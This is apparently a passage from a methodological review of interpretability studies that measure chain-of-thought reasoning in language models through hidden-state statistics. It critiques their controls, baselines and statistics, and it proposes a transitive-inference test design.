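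The first property is long-range correlation, measured by an exponent H. Typical fluctuations within a window of s tokens grow in proportion to s^H. A signal with H = 0.5 has no lasting trends, and higher values mean that its trends persist. Going from 4 to 16 tokens doubles the fluctuations at H = 0.5 and multiplies them by 2.6 at H = 0.7. Ugail and Howard give the highest score to H = 0.7, which is typical of an awake brain. The second property is how much the signals' synchrony varies over time. The final measure averages the two properties after expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its mean across all 75 replies, 15 from each of five conditions.

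| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| Prompts for proofs, puzzles and plans | 0.41 |
| Same prompts, noise added to weights in the last four layers | 0.19 |
| Same prompts, most attention heads removed from the last four layers | 0.17 |
| Same prompts, very random choice of tokens | −0.19 |
| Prompts to repeat a word or phrase | −0.58 |

Ugail and Howard report that, after correction for multiple comparisons, the unaltered model with reasoning prompts differed significantly only from the very random condition. They report a test statistic of 2.5 for the comparison with repetition, but the averages and standard errors in the paper imply about 8. One of these must be wrong, so it is unclear how well the measure distinguishes reasoning prompts from repetition.

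The researchers did not check whether any reply was correct. They call the first condition structured reasoning because of the prompts, but a model this small may not have produced a valid proof. Hsiao and Dutta found that GPT-2 XL, which is more than four times larger, scored 0% on proof by contradiction. The conditions also differ in more than the kind of task. Token choice was less random for repetition than for the reasoning prompts, and repeated text would make almost any signal more regular.

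One of their checks shows how much the measure depends on the words in the reply. They removed heads only from the last four of the model's 24 layers but recorded from much earlier layers, which the removal could affect only through the tokens the model writes. In the earliest layers they examined, the model with missing heads scored 0.44 and the intact model 0.20. This difference must come from the text, so feeding the same text through both models would remove it completely.

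### Model size and the shape of reasoning

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B on more than 25,000 CoT replies to legal, scientific, coding and maths problems. The main result is that effective dimension, again defined by 95% of the variance, fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one on legal problems, but stayed at 501 on maths and hardly changed on science (237 to 235). Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization" and concludes that scale reorganises some kinds of reasoning but not others.

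But Anderson calculated this dimension from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so it does not describe the reasoning text. It measures how much these states vary across questions, whereas the measure that Masoomi and colleagues used describes the states within one reply.

The value of 501 is also suspicious because it appears for both models on maths and for the smaller model on law, which suggests that the calculation stopped at 500 directions. If so, the actual dimension for maths could differ between the models even though the reported figures match. The number of questions also limits the dimension. The coding set has only 164 problems, so its dimension could not exceed 163 in either model.

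Anderson also reports that successive steps between hidden states point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every domain and both models. He interprets this as a universal oscillation in how transformers reason, but unrelated states would give a similar figure. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are independent and equally variable, the steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂ share h₂ with opposite signs, so their expected cosine similarity is about −0.5. Neighbouring tokens are often quite different words, so ordinary text without reasoning might also give −0.4.

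In another experiment, a small network predicted the last hidden state of a legal reply from the first state and the first step. A second network then decoded an answer from this prediction, which matched the answer the model went on to write 63.6% of the time, about 10 points above the baselines. Like the success probes, this shows that some information about the outcome is available very early. It does not measure accuracy, because a match counted even when the model's answer was wrong.

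The study tested only two models, so it can't establish a relationship between dimension and accuracy. The models also differ in version and in the width of their hidden states, so size is not the only possible cause of the differences.

### Controls and simple baselines

The table lists what each study compared and which simpler explanations it ruled out.

| Measure | Compared across | Prompt varied | Length controlled | Difficulty controlled | Simple baseline |
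|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probes | Questions | No | No | No | Question text comes within 2 to 7 points |
| Effective dimension of a reply | Easy and hard questions | No | Only by removing cut-off replies | No, difficulty is the outcome | Token count not reported |
| Seven features of a reply | Questions | No | Yes, with 64-token openings | No | Difficulty alone comes close |
| StALT | Questions, settings and checkpoints | Yes, by adding worked solutions | Roughly, on one dataset | Only where the questions stay the same | Token count often does as well |
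| Small-world index | Checkpoints and models | No | No | Yes, same questions | Model size gives nearly the same ranking |
| GPT-2 measure | Five conditions | Yes, along with other settings | Yes, 256 tokens | No | Not reported |
| Dimension in *The Geometry of Thought* | Two models | No | Not needed, since it precedes the reply | Yes, same questions | Limited by the number of questions |

The clearest comparison across prompts is still He and colleagues' negative result, that prompts could activate their reasoning feature more strongly without improving accuracy.

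### Testing a measure on transitivity

No published study has tested any of these measures on transitive inference. Such a test would be fairly easy to control, because researchers can generate as many problems as they need and set the difficulty by changing the number of people and the symbolic distance between the two being compared. Comparing only questions with the same distance would prevent a measure from tracking accuracy just because distant pairs need longer replies.

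To compare prompts, the researcher could calculate the change in the measure for each question:

difference = value under CoT − value under direct prompting

If the measure tracks what makes CoT work, it should differ more between the two prompts on questions the model gets right only with CoT than on questions it gets wrong under both, even among replies of equal length. Comparing the same question under both prompts also controls for question difficulty.

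Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice for this test because the model will often be right by luck. If it works out 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct answers will be guesses. Even a measure that perfectly identified which answers the model had worked out would separate right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.88. Asking for the full order of Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee would reduce the chance of a lucky answer from one in two to one in 24.
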